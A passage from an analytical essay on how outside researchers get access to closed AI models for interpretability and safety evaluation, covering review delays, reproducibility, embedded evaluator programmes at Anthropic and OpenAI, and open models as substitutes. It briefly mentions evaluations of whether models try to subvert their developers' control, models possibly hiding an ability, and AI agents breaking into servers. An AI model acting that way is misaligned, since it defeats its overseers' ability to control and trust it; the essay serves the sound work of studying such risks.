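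The autoencoders together have hundreds of billions of weights, several times as many as the models they describe. A closed host could perhaps build a similar collection and let visitors query it, but it couldn't release the collection without making a very large exception to its output limits.

### Slow answers and results nobody else can repeat

The effect of waiting depends on how long the visitor has. Charnock and colleagues' longest category for outside evaluations starts at 20 working days. Twenty days allow about 960 ten-minute attempts, but only ten if each waits two days for review. In the five working days that evaluators sometimes get, the same wait allows only two attempts, and the first will probably fail because of a bug.

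Ten attempts are enough to apply a method that already works, but not to develop a new one. Researchers choose projects with this limit in mind, so the host may never learn what work its delays prevented.

Access also affects whether researchers can repeat other people's results. At an October 2026 conference, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that reproducing a test may require access to the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Researchers the host hasn't admitted can't test a published probe for a closed model, because they can't run it on the model's internals.

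A host can partly solve this by letting a second team run the same code on the same version of the model. The host would have to keep old versions running and publish details such as the GPU type, the software version and any rounding of the weights. Michaelov and colleagues list these as common reasons why results don't repeat, and say that providers of closed models rarely disclose them. The second team would still need the host's permission. If it failed to replicate a finding that embarrassed the company, a sceptical reader might reasonably question how the team was chosen.

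### Letting a few people in further

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took a different approach, giving a handful of outsiders much deeper access than they could offer to hundreds.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them. The journalist Dmytro Sizov gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples of these categories in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

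The architecture category could complicate research on internals, because even an ordinary finding such as "the signal appears at layer 60 of 90" reveals part of a model's design. It is also unclear how much access METR has to Claude's activations, or whether its staff can run their own hooks.

The first large report shows how much may have to stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

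Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under much weaker terms. Their agreement let Anthropic veto publication altogether, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so their text contained less to protect. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, but deeper access probably leads to more redactions.

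OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which have different assignments on site. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can generate text from versions of the model saved during training.

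Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. The reviewers from Transluce can read the models' unedited written reasoning, but Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also request redactions, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

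Of the four assignments, only Goodfire's is explicitly about model internals. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

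There is another reason to question Goodfire's independence. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, which Anthropic has backed. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. This history doesn't make its findings wrong, but it does make independent replication more valuable.

Embedding has a clear security advantage because it involves far fewer accounts. With the illustrative 1% yearly risk per account, six accounts give about a 6% chance of at least one compromise, compared with 95% for 300. Each of the six can reach far more, though, including documents and colleagues' conversations that no bandwidth limit would protect. OpenAI's on-site machines should help with careless visitors, since a malicious package on a visitor's university laptop can't reach the model.

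Embedded teams can also study things that a hosted service would probably never offer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A research host that offers only released models has the same limitation. It could add versions saved during training, but each would be another full set of weights to guard.

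Still, six people can't replace 300. The six have a few weeks or months, the company approves who comes in, and they mostly work on questions settled in advance. A PhD student with an unusual idea about attention heads won't get a place at OpenAI. For circuit tracing and direct study of the weights, which fare worst in the table, a few vetted people on the company's own machines may well be the only realistic option. Probing and steering require less trust, so reserving them for insiders would be a waste.

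### Open models as substitutes

Researchers can avoid all of this by studying a model whose weights are public. They can then use every method in the table, nobody has to approve their code, and others can repeat the work. Researchers should keep their own copy of the model, since its developer may change it or take it down. For the largest models, they can share a service such as NDIF.

Some open projects release more than weights. Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory, also publishes its training data and methods. It describes a September 2026 project in which Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples used in preference training. Goodfire could also predict how the training would change the model and test targeted fixes. None of the four arrangements would have allowed this on a closed model, even if the host had shared activations freely, because the evidence was in the training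 data.

Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model enough to show that some behaviour is possible. Even open weights are only sometimes enough to explain the mechanism behind it, since an explanation may need the training data or code. Their two categories leave out a closed model whose activations visitors can read, which would fall somewhere in between.

The usual objection to substitutes, that open models are too weak, now applies much less to general questions about how language models work, because researchers can run probes on open models with a trillion weights. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees illustrated the objection with the example of telling a model to let *x* and *y* stand for certain words. In 2023, GPT-4 did this easily but an open model with 20 billion weights struggled, so there was little point in looking for the mechanism in the open model.

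Questions about one particular model still require access to that model. If a company's new model may be hiding an ability, or its agents have just broken into somebody's servers, a study of GLM-5 can suggest where to look but can't settle the question. Finished tools don't carry over either. A probe is a direction in one model's residual stream. Another model's stream may have a different width, and even if the width is the same, the same direction means something else there.

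The method does carry over from an open model to a closed one, and this may be the most practical use of open models for a visiting researcher. The visitor can make the 960 quick attempts at home, on a model nobody needs to protect, and arrive with a short program that needs only new training data. The host can review the program once. If the method then fails on the closed model, the visitor will want to know why and will have to ask for more access than the original plan required.
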